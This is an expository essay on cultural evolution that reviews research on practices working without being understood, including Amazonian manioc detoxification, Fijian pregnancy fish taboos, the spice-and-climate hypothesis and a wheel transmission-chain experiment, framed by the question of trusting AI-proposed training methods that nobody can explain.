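# Cultural traditions that work without anyone understanding why, and what they imply for AI-designed training methods

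## What it means for a practice to work without being understood

Many societies have kept techniques that work although the people who use them cannot explain why. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex recounts that Mexican cooks soaked maize in water with burnt seashells for thousands of years before scientists learned, in 1937, which vitamins were involved. Anthropologists who study cultural evolution (how a population's practices and beliefs change as people vary them, selectively copy some and pass them on) attribute such techniques to many generations of copying. Some psychologists give more credit to individual reasoning.

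The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to propose and refine training methods, the procedures that turn data and feedback into a working AI model, and people may be unable to say why a given method works. If people lived safely for centuries by techniques they could not explain, does that justify using training methods that nobody can explain? The answer depends on what the users of the old techniques did not understand, and on what kept those techniques safe and effective anyway.

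### Four states of knowledge

A person can know what a practice achieves (its function) without knowing how it does so (its mechanism). Anthropologists call a practice causally opaque when its users cannot tell which steps matter or why. Opacity comes in degrees, and it helps to distinguish four cases.

Some people know what a practice does but not how it works. Mercier and Morin point out in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon can taste and feel what the first stages of processing do to bitter manioc, a poisonous root, but know nothing of the chemistry.

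Some people use a practice without knowing what it does or why it works. Navajo elders told a writer for the Ellyn Satter Institute that blue cornmeal mush did not taste good to them without juniper ash. They used the ash for flavour, but it is also alkaline, and alkali frees the niacin and tryptophan in maize so that the body can absorb them. People who live on untreated maize risk pellagra, a disease of niacin deficiency. The oldest equipment for alkali treatment described in the Southern Foodways Alliance's *Malnourished* suggests that Mesoamerican cooks were treating maize this way at least 3,200 years ago. The elders' account is one writer's anecdote, and an earlier cook may have noticed that ash kept people healthy.

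A practice may also come with a false explanation. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt, believing that the bone showed them the way to the herd. In *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes at length, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests that the ritual helped by making the hunters' choices random. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter does best by being unpredictable, and people are bad at choosing at random. Henrich says only that the cracks were "probably" random and that the ritual "may" have helped. Confirming this would require comparing hunters who followed the bones with hunters who did not.

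The last case is partial understanding, in which people have rules of thumb for some of the practice. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of this by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers of northern Tanzania. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked each man to predict the effect of small changes to a bow, such as whether a greater distance between string and bow would make the arrow fly faster, slower or no differently. The researchers then compared the answers with engineering tests. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs and not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older men did no better than younger ones, so more years of making bows had apparently not improved their understanding.

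The differences matter when something goes wrong. A cook who adds ash only for the flavour, without knowing that it prevents illness, has no reason to keep it when a tastier or quicker recipe comes along. Henrich argues similarly that if the Naskapi hunters had learned that the bones foretold nothing, they would probably have gone back to their own hunches and hunted worse.

### The working parts of cultural evolution

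Joseph Henrich's earlier paper, *Decision-making, Cultural Transmission and Adaptation in Economic Anthropology*, defines cultural evolution as a change in the frequency or distribution of behaviours, ideas, beliefs and values. This definition does not imply improvement. To show how improvement could arise, Henrich imagines people who learn only by copying whoever has the most children. That person's tracking methods, food preferences and arrow-making then spread without anyone judging their merits. If some of these habits help people raise children, the group becomes better adapted over several generations. If none of them does, habits fluctuate without direction, and if everyone has the same number of children, the rule changes nothing. Henrich offers the rule as an illustration and does not claim that people follow it.

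The thought experiment contains the parts that any such process needs. People must do things differently (variation), and the differences must lead to results that others can see. Learners must prefer to copy some people or variants over others (selective copying), and copy accurately enough that gains last into the next generation (faithful transmission).

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) retells how Inuit hunters in West Greenland improved their kayaks partly by accident. When guns reached them, the hunters could not use them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and the fastenings tended to break, but younger hunters copied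 him anyway, perhaps because of his standing. Their own plates were crude, and out of embarrassment they hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to hold the kayak steady enough for shooting. Fifty years of small improvements then produced the modern kayak keel.

Boyd and colleagues explain that performance changes smoothly near any design, so about half of small random changes are improvements, unless the design is already at its best. Large random changes usually fail to improve it. A learner who starts from a good inherited bow therefore has a far better chance of making a good one than a learner who starts from nothing, as long as the design was passed on accurately.

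Payoff-biased copying, one of two forms of selective copying that recur in this literature, means copying the people or variants seen to get the best results. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, less tapered and has a different plait in the sinew. You copy all three features, although only the plait makes the difference. The thickness and taper add noise, but the better plait spreads as long as plait and power are reliably correlated across many bows. Causal knowledge would help you discard the irrelevant features, but the process can work without it.

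Conformist copying is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose that seven of ten neighbours soak a root overnight. A learner who imitates one neighbour at random has a 70 per cent chance of soaking it too. A conformist learner has a higher chance, perhaps 85 per cent, and over generations of such learners the minority practice will disappear. This protects good techniques against careless or impatient individuals, but it protects bad ones equally well, because a practice's popularity is evidence of its results only if something else has already made the better practice common. Payoff-biased copying does respond to results, but only to those that people can notice and act on, and these may differ from the results that matter.

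### Two views of what does the work

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans live in a "cognitive niche", an idea the psychologist Steven Pinker develops in *The cognitive niche*. Animals and plants evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour and poison. Humans get round these defences by cooperating and by reasoning about cause and effect. They devise tools and tricks in their heads, Pinker writes, and refine them by feedback "in the lifetimes of individuals", while their prey can respond only over evolutionary time. He counts the detoxification of plants among the achievements of such reasoning. He illustrates it with an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects, smoked it out, sealed the exits that the smoke revealed, and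 dug where they heard movement. After several holes turned up nothing, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the knot. They found the animal on the next attempt. Pinker grants that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge, but he holds that language and teaching spread what reasoning discovers.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that humans occupy a "cultural niche". They accept that people are clever, but say nobody is clever enough to work out alone what life in any one habitat requires. Their main evidence concerns people who lost access to a tradition or never had it. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's well-equipped expedition near King William Island in the Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium, and all his men died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in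 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland apparently lost their older, knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s, and with them the kayak, the fish spear and the bow. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them for some forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island brought them back.

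These cases are strong evidence that such technologies build up through many people's contributions, since no single person reinvents the kayak. They are much weaker evidence that people didn't understand why the technologies worked. Each contributor to the Inuit parka may have fully understood his or her own improvement, and Franklin's men would still have died.

Boyd and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds to the idea that culture merely spreads the cost of discovery. Suppose working out the right behaviour brings a benefit *b* at a cost *c*, so someone who learns alone gains *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids the cost, but the behaviour he copies suits present conditions only with probability *q*, so he gains *qb* on average. While imitators are rare, *q* is close to 1 and they do better than learners, so imitation spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other imitators, and *q*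 falls because conditions may have changed since anyone in the chain learned the behaviour directly. Imitation stops spreading when *qb* = *b* − *c*, and everyone then gains *b* − *c*, the same as before anyone imitated.

In this model, copying raises the average only if it helps the population produce better behaviour. It can do so by letting people copy when a problem is hard and investigate when it is easy, by letting small improvements accumulate, or by directing learners to successful people. This is a difficulty for a theory in which people make discoveries by reasoning and culture only spreads them. Reasoning could still produce the variants people choose among, and the first of the three ways requires somebody to investigate.

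The two views make different predictions about what users know. If a technique develops mainly through reasoning, people should pass on the understanding along with the technique, whereas if it develops mainly through copying, users will often not know why a design includes a given feature. The Hadza interviews partly support both views. Boyd concludes from them that a complex technology can evolve with only partial understanding, and Harris says that the two models need not exclude each other. However, partial knowledge among present-day users cannot settle what the inventors knew, because understanding can fade while a technique persists.

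The cultural side has since extended its claim beyond foragers. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) reject what they call the "myth of the heroic brain" and argue that most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation, which is why several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection. These cases are good evidence that the ideas were in circulation, but poor evidence that inventions work without being understood, since the inventors of calculus had a fair grasp of what they were doing.

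### The further claim about trust

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues that natural selection favoured people who place their faith in inherited practice "over their own intuitions and personal experiences". His reasoning starts from causal opacity, the difficulty of seeing what each step in a practice does. Suppose a learner drops a laborious step from a long recipe because it seems to do nothing. If the harm takes years to appear, she will never connect it with the missing step. In a world full of such recipes, people who copied faithfully would leave more descendants than those who changed the steps, and people would come to copy practices before asking why they worked, if they asked at all.

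Mercier and Morin accept that traditions carry techniques too intricate for one person to invent, but not that people are disposed to copy uncritically. The first claim is weaker, and it could be true even if everybody judged each step by its results. The second is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence. For example, a cook who likes the taste of the Navajo elders' ash can keep adding it without any faith in her ancestors. Mercier and Morin concede, about a similar case, that the taste may itself be acquired, in which case people copied first and came to like the taste as a result.

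Experiments on "overimitation" supply some of the evidence Henrich needs. An adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. People keep copying the irrelevant steps when they are alone, and even when the experimenter has told them not to. The habit grows stronger with age if the problem is opaque enough, and it appears in the Kalahari as well as among Western students. These experiments cannot measure how much time and effort people will put into faithful copying, because an extra tap on a box takes only a second, while a laborious recipe may take hours every day.

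Even if Henrich is right about the disposition, a given practice may not deserve that trust. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that people who adopt common behaviour against their own judgement will also adopt harmful behaviour if the harm is not obvious. The Notre Dame essay adds the philosophical objection that selection favours traditions that help people survive and reproduce, and such traditions need not be true, pleasant, moral or efficient. The long life of a practice is therefore evidence only about the effects that influenced who survived and whom others copied.

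### Where training methods come in

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A training method is any part of that procedure, such as the rule for updating the numbers after each batch of examples, the scheme for rewarding some outputs and penalising others, or the way of choosing the data. Engineers can show that a method works without agreeing on why. They train two models that differ only in the method, give both the same tasks, and keep the method whose model does better. They then know one function of the method, which is to raise scores on those tasks, much as a bow-maker knows that a certain plait sends the arrow farther. They may have several competing explanations or none, and they may not know what else the method has done to the model, because they compared only what they chose to measure. This is true even of methods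 that people devise. When an AI system or an automated search proposes the method, there may also be no human inventor who had a reason for it.

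## Manioc, pregnancy taboos and spices: testing whether unexplained practices protect people

Henrich's case for trusting inherited practice depends on examples of people avoiding a harm whose cause they could not have identified. His best-known example is manioc processing in the Amazon. Writers on cultural evolution also cite food taboos in Fiji and the heavy use of spices in hot countries. Researchers have checked all three against data, which support the spice example least.

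### How Tukanoan women make bitter manioc edible

Manioc (cassava) is the staple of more than 750 million people and the only staple crop that can kill those who eat it unprepared. Depending on the variety, a kilogram of fresh root can release from under 10 to over 500 milligrams of cyanide. Roots below about 100 milligrams are called "sweet", and people can eat them after ordinary roasting or boiling. Roots above that level are called "bitter" and need much more processing.

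The Tukanoans could avoid the work by growing sweet manioc, yet they mostly plant the bitter kind. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, explain this partly by yield. In ten Tukanoan gardens and a control garden, the bitter plants produced more than the sweet ones, probably because insects and disease harm them less. Wilson and Dufour add that Tukanoan women choose among varieties mainly by the food they want to make.

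An undamaged manioc root contains very little free cyanide. Its cells hold a compound called linamarin in an inner compartment and an enzyme called linamarase in their walls. The Conversation's *The perilous past and promising future of a toxic but nourishing crop* explains that crushing or chewing the root breaks the cells and brings the two together. The enzyme strips a sugar from the linamarin and leaves acetone cyanohydrin, an unstable compound that breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. Chemists call these cyanide-bearing substances cyanogens. Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates readily, so a cook can remove it once it has formed, but it has to form before anyone eats the root.

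This is why boiling alone can fail to detoxify bitter roots. Heat destroys the linamarase before it can break down much of the linamarin, which survives boiling. Gut bacteria have similar enzymes, which then release cyanide inside the body.

Tukanoan women start by scraping the skin off the roots and grating the flesh. Grating is the essential chemical step because it tears the cells open and lets the enzyme reach the linamarin. The review *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* rates pounding or crushing as the most effective way of removing linamarin for the same reason. The women then wash the pulp and separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. The water carries away much of the cyanide and cyanohydrin.

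The women boil the liquid and drink it. Boiling fails with a whole root but works here because the enzyme has already acted on the grated pulp, so the heat only has to drive off the products. The starch and fibre sit for about two days while the remaining linamarin keeps breaking down, gas escapes and microbes begin to ferment the mixture. Finally, the women bake the solids into a flat bread on a griddle, which removes most of the cyanide that is left.

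Darna Dufour, an anthropologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, measured the cyanide in manioc at successive stages of processing. The amount fell at every stage and was negligible by the end. She found that Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent of the cyanogens.

*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports cyanide levels at each stage of a simpler process, in which workers grind, press and roast the roots to make dry flour. The fresh roots held 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, the ground roots 149, the pressed pulp 68 and the roasted flour 5. Grinding can break down much of the linamarin while barely changing the total, because the measurement counts linamarin and its breakdown products together. Pressing and roasting then remove what grinding has released. Someone who judged each step by the cyanide left immediately afterwards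 would drop the grinding and make the later steps useless.

Waiting can look equally pointless. For a second type of flour, workers soak the roots before grinding them. Those roots held 321 milligrams of poison at the start, 297 after one day of soaking and 64 after four days, so a cook who stopped after one day would have left more than nine-tenths of the poison in them. Tukanoan women rest grated solids instead of soaking whole roots, so these numbers do not apply directly to their method, but they make it plausible that a two-day rest matters.

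### Could taste explain the two-day rest?

Henrich's argument is about the harm manioc can still do after it stops tasting bitter. A badly processed root causes vomiting and stomach pain within hours, and anyone can learn from that. Small amounts of cyanide over many years cause goitre (a swollen thyroid gland in the neck) and nerve damage, which are much harder to connect with a food that everybody eats every day. A Tukanoan girl learning the technique has also rarely, if ever, seen anyone poisoned, because the technique works. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on manioc, so they should be strongly tempted to skip steps. Henrich thinks their faith in inherited practice stops them.

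Mercier and Morin object that most of the procedure doesn't require faith, because people can notice what the early stages do. The two-day rest is harder to explain this way, because the residue it removes is too small to taste or to cause sudden illness. They emailed Dufour to ask whether the rest affected the food, and she replied that it helps fermentation, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture. The Tukanoans prefer it that way, and they often remark on how well a particular woman makes bread.

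Dufour also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort", which weakens Henrich's story more than the point about flavour does. The quarter of a day goes mainly on scraping, grating and washing, whose results people can taste. Resting the solids takes no labour, so a woman who skipped it would save almost no working time, and although her bread would be ready sooner, she would like it less.

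There is good evidence that the taste of a raw cassava root helps indicate how toxic it is. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* compares 132 roots from varieties that farmers called "cool" with 360 from varieties they called "bitter". The cool roots averaged 29 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and the bitter roots 153. Farmers predicted a root's toxicity better if they tasted its tip. A trained panel's bitterness scores accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in cyanogenic glucosides, the group of compounds that includes linamarin.

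Even so, taste is an imperfect guide, since some "cool" roots reached 123 milligrams and some "bitter" ones held only 22. More importantly, these were raw roots, while the argument over resting is about the residue in dough that has already lost its bitterness. People who can taste the difference between 29 and 153 milligrams may not be able to detect a much smaller amount.

The sour taste that Dufour described comes from fermentation, so it is also a different signal from the bitterness. Tukanoan cooks who rest their dough for the flavour also make the bread safer, because the same two days produce both effects. If a cook found a way to sour the dough in an afternoon, the bread might taste right and still contain more cyanide than before.

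Henrich has to explain how resting the dough became common. If nobody could see its benefit, nobody could have copied it for that reason. Families that rested their dough might have had healthier children, and the habit might have spread through those children or through neighbours who admired such families, but Henrich offers no records of households that differed in this way. Mercier and Morin can explain why people would keep resting the dough without any thought of health, but not, except as luck, why the preferred waiting time is also long enough to be safe. They also allow that the preference may itself be a product of copying.

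They propose having people from various cultures taste bread made from rested and unrested manioc. If most preferred the rested bread, taste alone could keep the practice going, whatever the Tukanoans believe about their ancestors. If only the Tukanoans preferred it, they probably copied the practice first and acquired the taste later. Tasters brought up on sourdough could complicate the result, because they might like the rested bread for its sourness. It would also help to measure the cyanide in each loaf, because Henrich's argument depends on resting removing enough of it to prevent harm.

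### Was the processing for detoxification at all?

Both sides assume that people process manioc to make it safe, but the processing may have begun as a way to store it. Manioc roots keep well in the ground but rot soon after harvest, so people who want to store them have to turn them into flour or bread. Sweet manioc can go through the same grating, soaking and pressing. On one hypothesis, early farmers grew sweet varieties and processed them only for storage. Because the processing also removed cyanide, farmers would no longer have had a reason to reject more toxic plants, which then spread because they resisted pests and yielded more.

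Nobody has settled this, partly because geneticists do not yet know how the sweet and bitter varieties are related or how toxic the wild ancestor's roots were. If the hypothesis is right, nobody had to discover by trial and error how to detoxify a deadly root. Each generation only needed to make food that kept, and the processing allowed the plants to become more poisonous over time. The crop and the technique would still be well adapted to each other without anyone having planned it, but manioc would be a poor example of people being saved by faithfully copying steps that seemed useless.

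It is also uncertain how much of the Tukanoans' good health comes from the processing. Konzo, a paralysis of the legs caused by cyanide in the diet, has never appeared in South America, although it occurs in parts of Africa where many processing methods remove just as much cyanide. Fish may account for part of the difference. The body needs sulphur to turn cyanide into a less harmful compound, and fish, the main source of protein for many Amazonian peoples, is rich in sulphur-containing amino acids. It also supplies iodine, which protects against goitre. Researchers cannot separate the effects of processing and diet without measurements of cyanide products in the blood or urine of Amazonian manioc eaters.

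### Fish taboos in Fiji

The harm is easier to count in Fiji. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages of 100 to 250 people on Yasawa Island. The villagers grew yams and cassava and got most of their protein from reef fish. Women avoid eating certain sea animals while pregnant or breastfeeding, because the community forbids it and people expect social or supernatural punishment for breaking the taboo.

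The hazard is ciguatera, the most common form of fish poisoning. A microscopic organism living among seaweeds makes the toxins, which accumulate up the food chain, so large predatory fish carry the most. Victims suffer diarrhoea and nerve symptoms such as tingling, sometimes for months. The toxins can harm a foetus and can reach a baby through breast milk. The researchers asked 60 randomly chosen adults about illness after eating seafood, and 58 per cent recalled at least one poisoning. Those who had been ill averaged 2.1 episodes.

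The team interviewed all the mothers in the villages. The women first listed from memory the foods forbidden in pregnancy, then went through a checklist of 17 foods that included both dangerous sea animals and ordinary items. More than 87 per cent said that rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle were forbidden, and these were exactly the toxic species on the checklist. Fewer than five per cent named any of seven other items, among them yams, cassava and fruit. The women's own lists added red snapper, which is also known to be highly toxic, and left out the great majority of fish.

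This match is the best evidence in the study. Moray eels and turtles are prized in Yasawa, so the women were not simply giving up foods they disliked. The taboos also seem to be old and widespread. In the early 1930s, an ethnographer at the opposite end of the Fijian islands recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels under the same name Yasawans use now.

Henrich and Henrich then estimated how often women fell ill, using reproductive histories from 75 women that covered 269 pregnancies. The women recalled when they had suffered fish poisoning. An adult woman who was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding had a 7.0 per cent chance of being poisoned in a year. The yearly rate was about 4.8 per cent in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding, reductions of roughly 30 and 60 per cent. Over the whole of pregnancy the rate was lower, at 4.3 per cent, but many women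 avoid all fish in the first three months because the smell disgusts them, and that protection doesn't come from the taboos.

The absolute benefit is modest. The women spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference in rates, they would prevent about 0.27 poisonings per woman over her lifetime, or about one for every four women. The benefit to their babies may matter more, but the study did not measure it.

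Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the taboos caused the difference. Almost everybody kept the taboos, so they could not compare women who kept them with women who broke them. They instead compared the same women at different times of life, but much else changes during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The rate of poisoning is also lowest during breastfeeding, which the taboos do not easily explain because they loosen then. Only a slim majority of breastfeeding women still avoid shark, and fewer than half avoid turtle. Henrich and Henrich suggest that pregnancy makes women more sensitive to the toxins and that resistance recovers after the birth. They add that breastfeeding women report craving fish, which makes it less likely that they fell ill less often because they ate less of it. But cravings do not show how much fish the women ate, and the study relied on women's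 memories of when they had been ill.

### Whom the women copied

Henrich and Henrich also asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Fewer than five per cent mentioned direct experience or observation, and all of these women had learned from other people too. Most named their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third named elders outside the close family, and nearly a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, or wise women, whom villagers respect for their knowledge of birth, childcare and traditional medicine.

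The team asked everyone over the age of seven in two of the villages to name the wise women. Sixty-one people received at least one nomination, one of them received 60, and 111 received none. Women received more nominations if they were older, if they had more schooling, or if others rated them as knowing more about medicinal plants.

Henrich and Henrich explain how this pattern could keep the taboos accurate. Most women can learn the taboos with little effort from their families, who usually have them right. If everyone learned only from her own mother, small errors would build up over the generations. A minority can correct these errors by checking what they learned at home against what the most respected women say, provided that those women have better knowledge.

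The study shows that villagers agree about who is wise, and that age and a reputation for plant knowledge are part of the reason. It does not establish the last condition, because it does not show that the wise women or those who learned from them suffered fewer poisonings, or that anyone chose them for that reason. The evidence is therefore consistent with payoff-biased copying but does not demonstrate it. Villagers could defer to the wise women just as consistently if the women taught something useless.

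The study also does not rule out that the people who created the taboos understood the danger. Fijians have a name for fish poisoning, *ika gaga*, and more than half the adults have had it, so villagers almost certainly know that seafood sometimes makes people ill. An ancestor who knew that moray eels were dangerous could have reasoned that a pregnant woman should avoid them. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich reports that present-day women had no shared explanation. Many did not know why the foods were forbidden, others called it custom, and some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. These answers are good evidence that women do not pass on reasons with the rules but, as with the Hadza bow-makers, they cannot show what the inventors knew.

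### Taboos that protect nobody

Some women also avoided foods that posed no comparable danger. Between about 13 and 37 per cent reported pregnancy taboos on octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eels, land meat or spices. Porcupine fish can be very toxic, but skilled preparation makes it safe. The freshwater eels are not toxic.

Henrich and Henrich suspected that some women had extended the taboo on moray eels to freshwater eels because the two animals look alike. They first confirmed that villagers regard them as similar. They then reasoned that women who knew the taboos less well would rely more on such guesses. The women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the majority about the other foods 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the rest. The difference is small and their one-sided statistical test is lenient, but the result is in the direction they predicted.

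The octopus taboo seems to come from confusion over how to classify the animal. When the researchers asked 140 adults to classify squid and octopus, 44 per cent said fish and 39 per cent chose the word for other animals. Henrich and Henrich think people are wary of creatures that fit no familiar group, especially as food. This cannot explain why women avoid shark, rock cod and moray eel, which over 90 per cent classified as fish, and that supports the researchers' main argument.

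About a fifth of the women avoided land meat, which in every case meant pork. The researchers attribute this to a general suspicion of meat, which carries more parasites and germs than plants do. They did not show that Yasawan pork is safe for pregnant women, so calling this taboo useless is partly a guess. In all these cases the women erred on the side of caution, and an unnecessary taboo does little harm where there is plenty of other food. Such errors probably survive alongside the useful rules because people don't fall ill from avoiding a food like octopus, so they have no reason to reconsider.

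### Why hot countries use more spice

Henrich and Henrich mention spices alongside manioc and alkali-treated maize as a practice that protects people without their knowing how. The idea comes from *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices* (1998) by Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman. Food spoils faster in the heat, and many spices kill or slow bacteria in the laboratory, so people in hot countries might have come to use more spice because it kept them healthier.

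Billing and Sherman counted the use of 43 spices in 4,578 meat recipes from 93 traditional cookbooks, covering 36 countries. In hotter countries, more of the recipes contained spices, the average recipe contained more of them, and cooks made more use of the spices with the strongest effect on bacteria. The researchers considered other explanations, such as that spices hide the taste of spoiled meat or cool people by making them sweat, and judged that their data supported none of them. They accepted that people add spices because they like the taste, but argued that this taste had spread because those who enjoyed spicy food were ill less often. On this view, explaining a practice by taste doesn't rule out selection, which also matters in the argument over manioc bread.

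The weak point was the comparison between countries. If five neighbouring hot countries inherited their cooking from one earlier culture, they may not be five independent confirmations of the hypothesis, because their use of spice may come from a single event that had nothing to do with climate. Hot countries also tend to be poorer, and poverty brings more infectious disease, different diets and different ways of storing food. Any of these could produce a correlation between heat and spice.

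The evolutionary biologist Lindell Bromham and colleagues addressed both problems in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation to reducing infection risk* (2021). They analysed 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines, containing 93 spices, and accounted for shared cultural ancestry and the distance between cuisines. Temperature no longer explained how much spice people used, and neither did the diversity of a region's cultures, plants, crops or naturally growing spices.

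The researchers did find more spice where health was worse, but spicier cuisines also went with lower incomes and more road deaths. Spices can't cause or prevent road deaths. If spice use is correlated with car accidents about as strongly as with food poisoning, its correlation with food poisoning is not evidence that spices protect against it.

Spices may still protect people in some kitchens. Bromham and colleagues did not test whether a particular dish keeps longer with garlic in it, and the laboratory findings on bacteria stand. Their analysis undermines the inference from a geographic pattern in spice use to the conclusion that spices were selected for because they protect people. That inference had looked convincing because each part of the explanation was plausible and the original correlation was real.

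### What would show that selection shaped a practice

A practice can benefit people without having spread for that reason. To show that it is an adaptation, meaning that it became or stayed common because of its benefit, researchers first need to measure the benefit in the outcome that matters. For manioc, Dufour measured the poison left in the food, not illness in the people who ate it. For pregnancy taboos, Henrich and Henrich counted illnesses, but relied on people's memories of them. Billing and Sherman had neither kind of measurement, and inferred the benefit of spices from where they were popular and how bacteria responded to them in the lab.

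The practice should also match the hazard in specific ways that its other effects would not produce. The Fijian taboos fit, since they single out the toxic species and leave most fish alone. Manioc processing seems to fit too, because people who grow sweet varieties often just boil or roast them, while growers of bitter varieties use the long procedure. But the storage hypothesis predicts the same match in reverse, because plants can become more toxic wherever people already process the roots for storage. It takes historical evidence to tell whether the processing adapted to the toxicity or the other way around.

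The hardest part of testing these practices is ruling out rival explanations. The spice hypothesis failed when tested against poverty and inherited similarity between cultures, and taste, diet and the need for storage all complicate the explanation of manioc processing. For the Fijian taboos, the main rival explanation is that someone worked out the danger and told the others. Ruling out these rivals requires comparing people who differ in what they do but are otherwise alike. A successful tradition tends to remove those differences. Once nearly every woman in Yasawa avoids moray eel, for example, researchers have few women who eat it to compare with the rest. Comparison becomes possible again when people drop a step, or take up a crop without the recipe that made it safe.

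## How a technique improves while its users' understanding does not

The first people who rested manioc dough for two days can't be interviewed, so what they understood is unknown. Researchers therefore start small traditions in the laboratory, where they can time every version of a technique and test what each user knows. They usually use a transmission chain, in which each participant inherits the previous participant's solutions, tries to improve on them and passes on new ones. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes similar early experiments, in which Caldwell and Millen had people take turns making paper aeroplanes or building towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. The aeroplanes flew farther and the towers grew taller as new people replaced old ones, although everyone had the same amount of time.

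In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published a chain experiment that also tested participants' understanding. People often cite it as proof that a technique can improve while its users understand it no better. Other researchers have since repeated and altered the experiment, and disputed what it shows.

### A wheel that got faster

Fourteen chains of five French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a slope as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight of about 100 grams that could be set at any of 12 distances from the axle, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Each participant had five attempts. They chose a setting on a computer, an experimenter arranged the real wheel to match, and the computer timed it over about a metre of track. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the last two settings the previous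 participant had tried, with their speeds. To encourage participants to leave good settings behind, part of each person's pay depended on how well the next person's first two wheels did.

A wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, which is how hard it is to get the wheel spinning, and its centre of mass, which is the point where it would balance. Setting the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia. If the centre of mass starts above the axle and on the downhill side, its fall gives the wheel an extra push. No design can get the full benefit of both, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin. Good designs keep most of the weights close in and set the top one, or the top and downhill ones, farther out.

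After their fifth attempt, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that, on the last attempt, the wheels of the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and those of the fifth people averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so four handovers closed roughly seven-tenths of the gap. Understanding did not improve, as the first participants scored 4.60 out of 10 on the test and the fifth scored 4.47. Someone guessing among three answers would score about 3.3, so both groups knew something about the wheel.

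No step in this process required anyone to know why a wheel was fast. A participant could start from the better of the two inherited settings, move a weight or two, and go back if the wheel slowed down. People's first attempts were often slower than the wheels they had inherited, because they were trying something new. After the third attempt, the computer reminded them that their last two settings would go to the next person, so they could experiment early and return to a good design before passing it on.

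The evidence that understanding did not improve is weaker than the evidence that speed did. With 14 chains, the data rule out a large improvement in understanding, but they are consistent with a gain of up to a quarter of a point per generation, which would add up to a whole point by the fifth person.

Conditions in the experiment were also unusually good for selecting better wheels. A wheel took less than half a minute to roll down the track, the computer then displayed its exact speed, and speed was the only result that mattered. A Tukanoan cook learns much less about the cyanide left in her bread by tasting it.

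### Why written explanations did not help

Derex and his colleagues tested whether passing on explanations would help people improve the wheel. They ran another 14 chains in which each participant also wrote a short theory for the next one, completing a sentence that began "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Speed rose about as quickly as before. Test scores again barely changed, though the last people in these chains did slightly better than their counterparts in the chains without theories.

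Part of the reason is that the theories were poor. Of the 56 that participants inherited, 15 correctly described only the effect of inertia, 17 described only the effect of the centre of mass, six covered both, and 18 contained nothing useful about either.

Even a correct theory about one property could hinder learning about another. Suppose you inherit a note telling you to keep the weights close to the axle. You try compact, balanced wheels, and they do well, so the advice seems right. You never build an unbalanced wheel, so you never see that a slight imbalance can help. In the test, participants who had inherited a theory about inertia did better than people with no theory on the inertia questions, but worse on the centre-of-mass questions. Those who had inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The gain on one set of questions cancelled the loss on the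 other.

The researchers wanted to know whether the notes had stopped people from noticing the evidence or had only limited what they tried. They looked at participants who had been given no theory but made only balanced wheels, and found the same lopsided knowledge. This suggests that people learned little about unbalanced wheels because they hadn't built any. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of those participants may have built balanced wheels because of a theory they already had.

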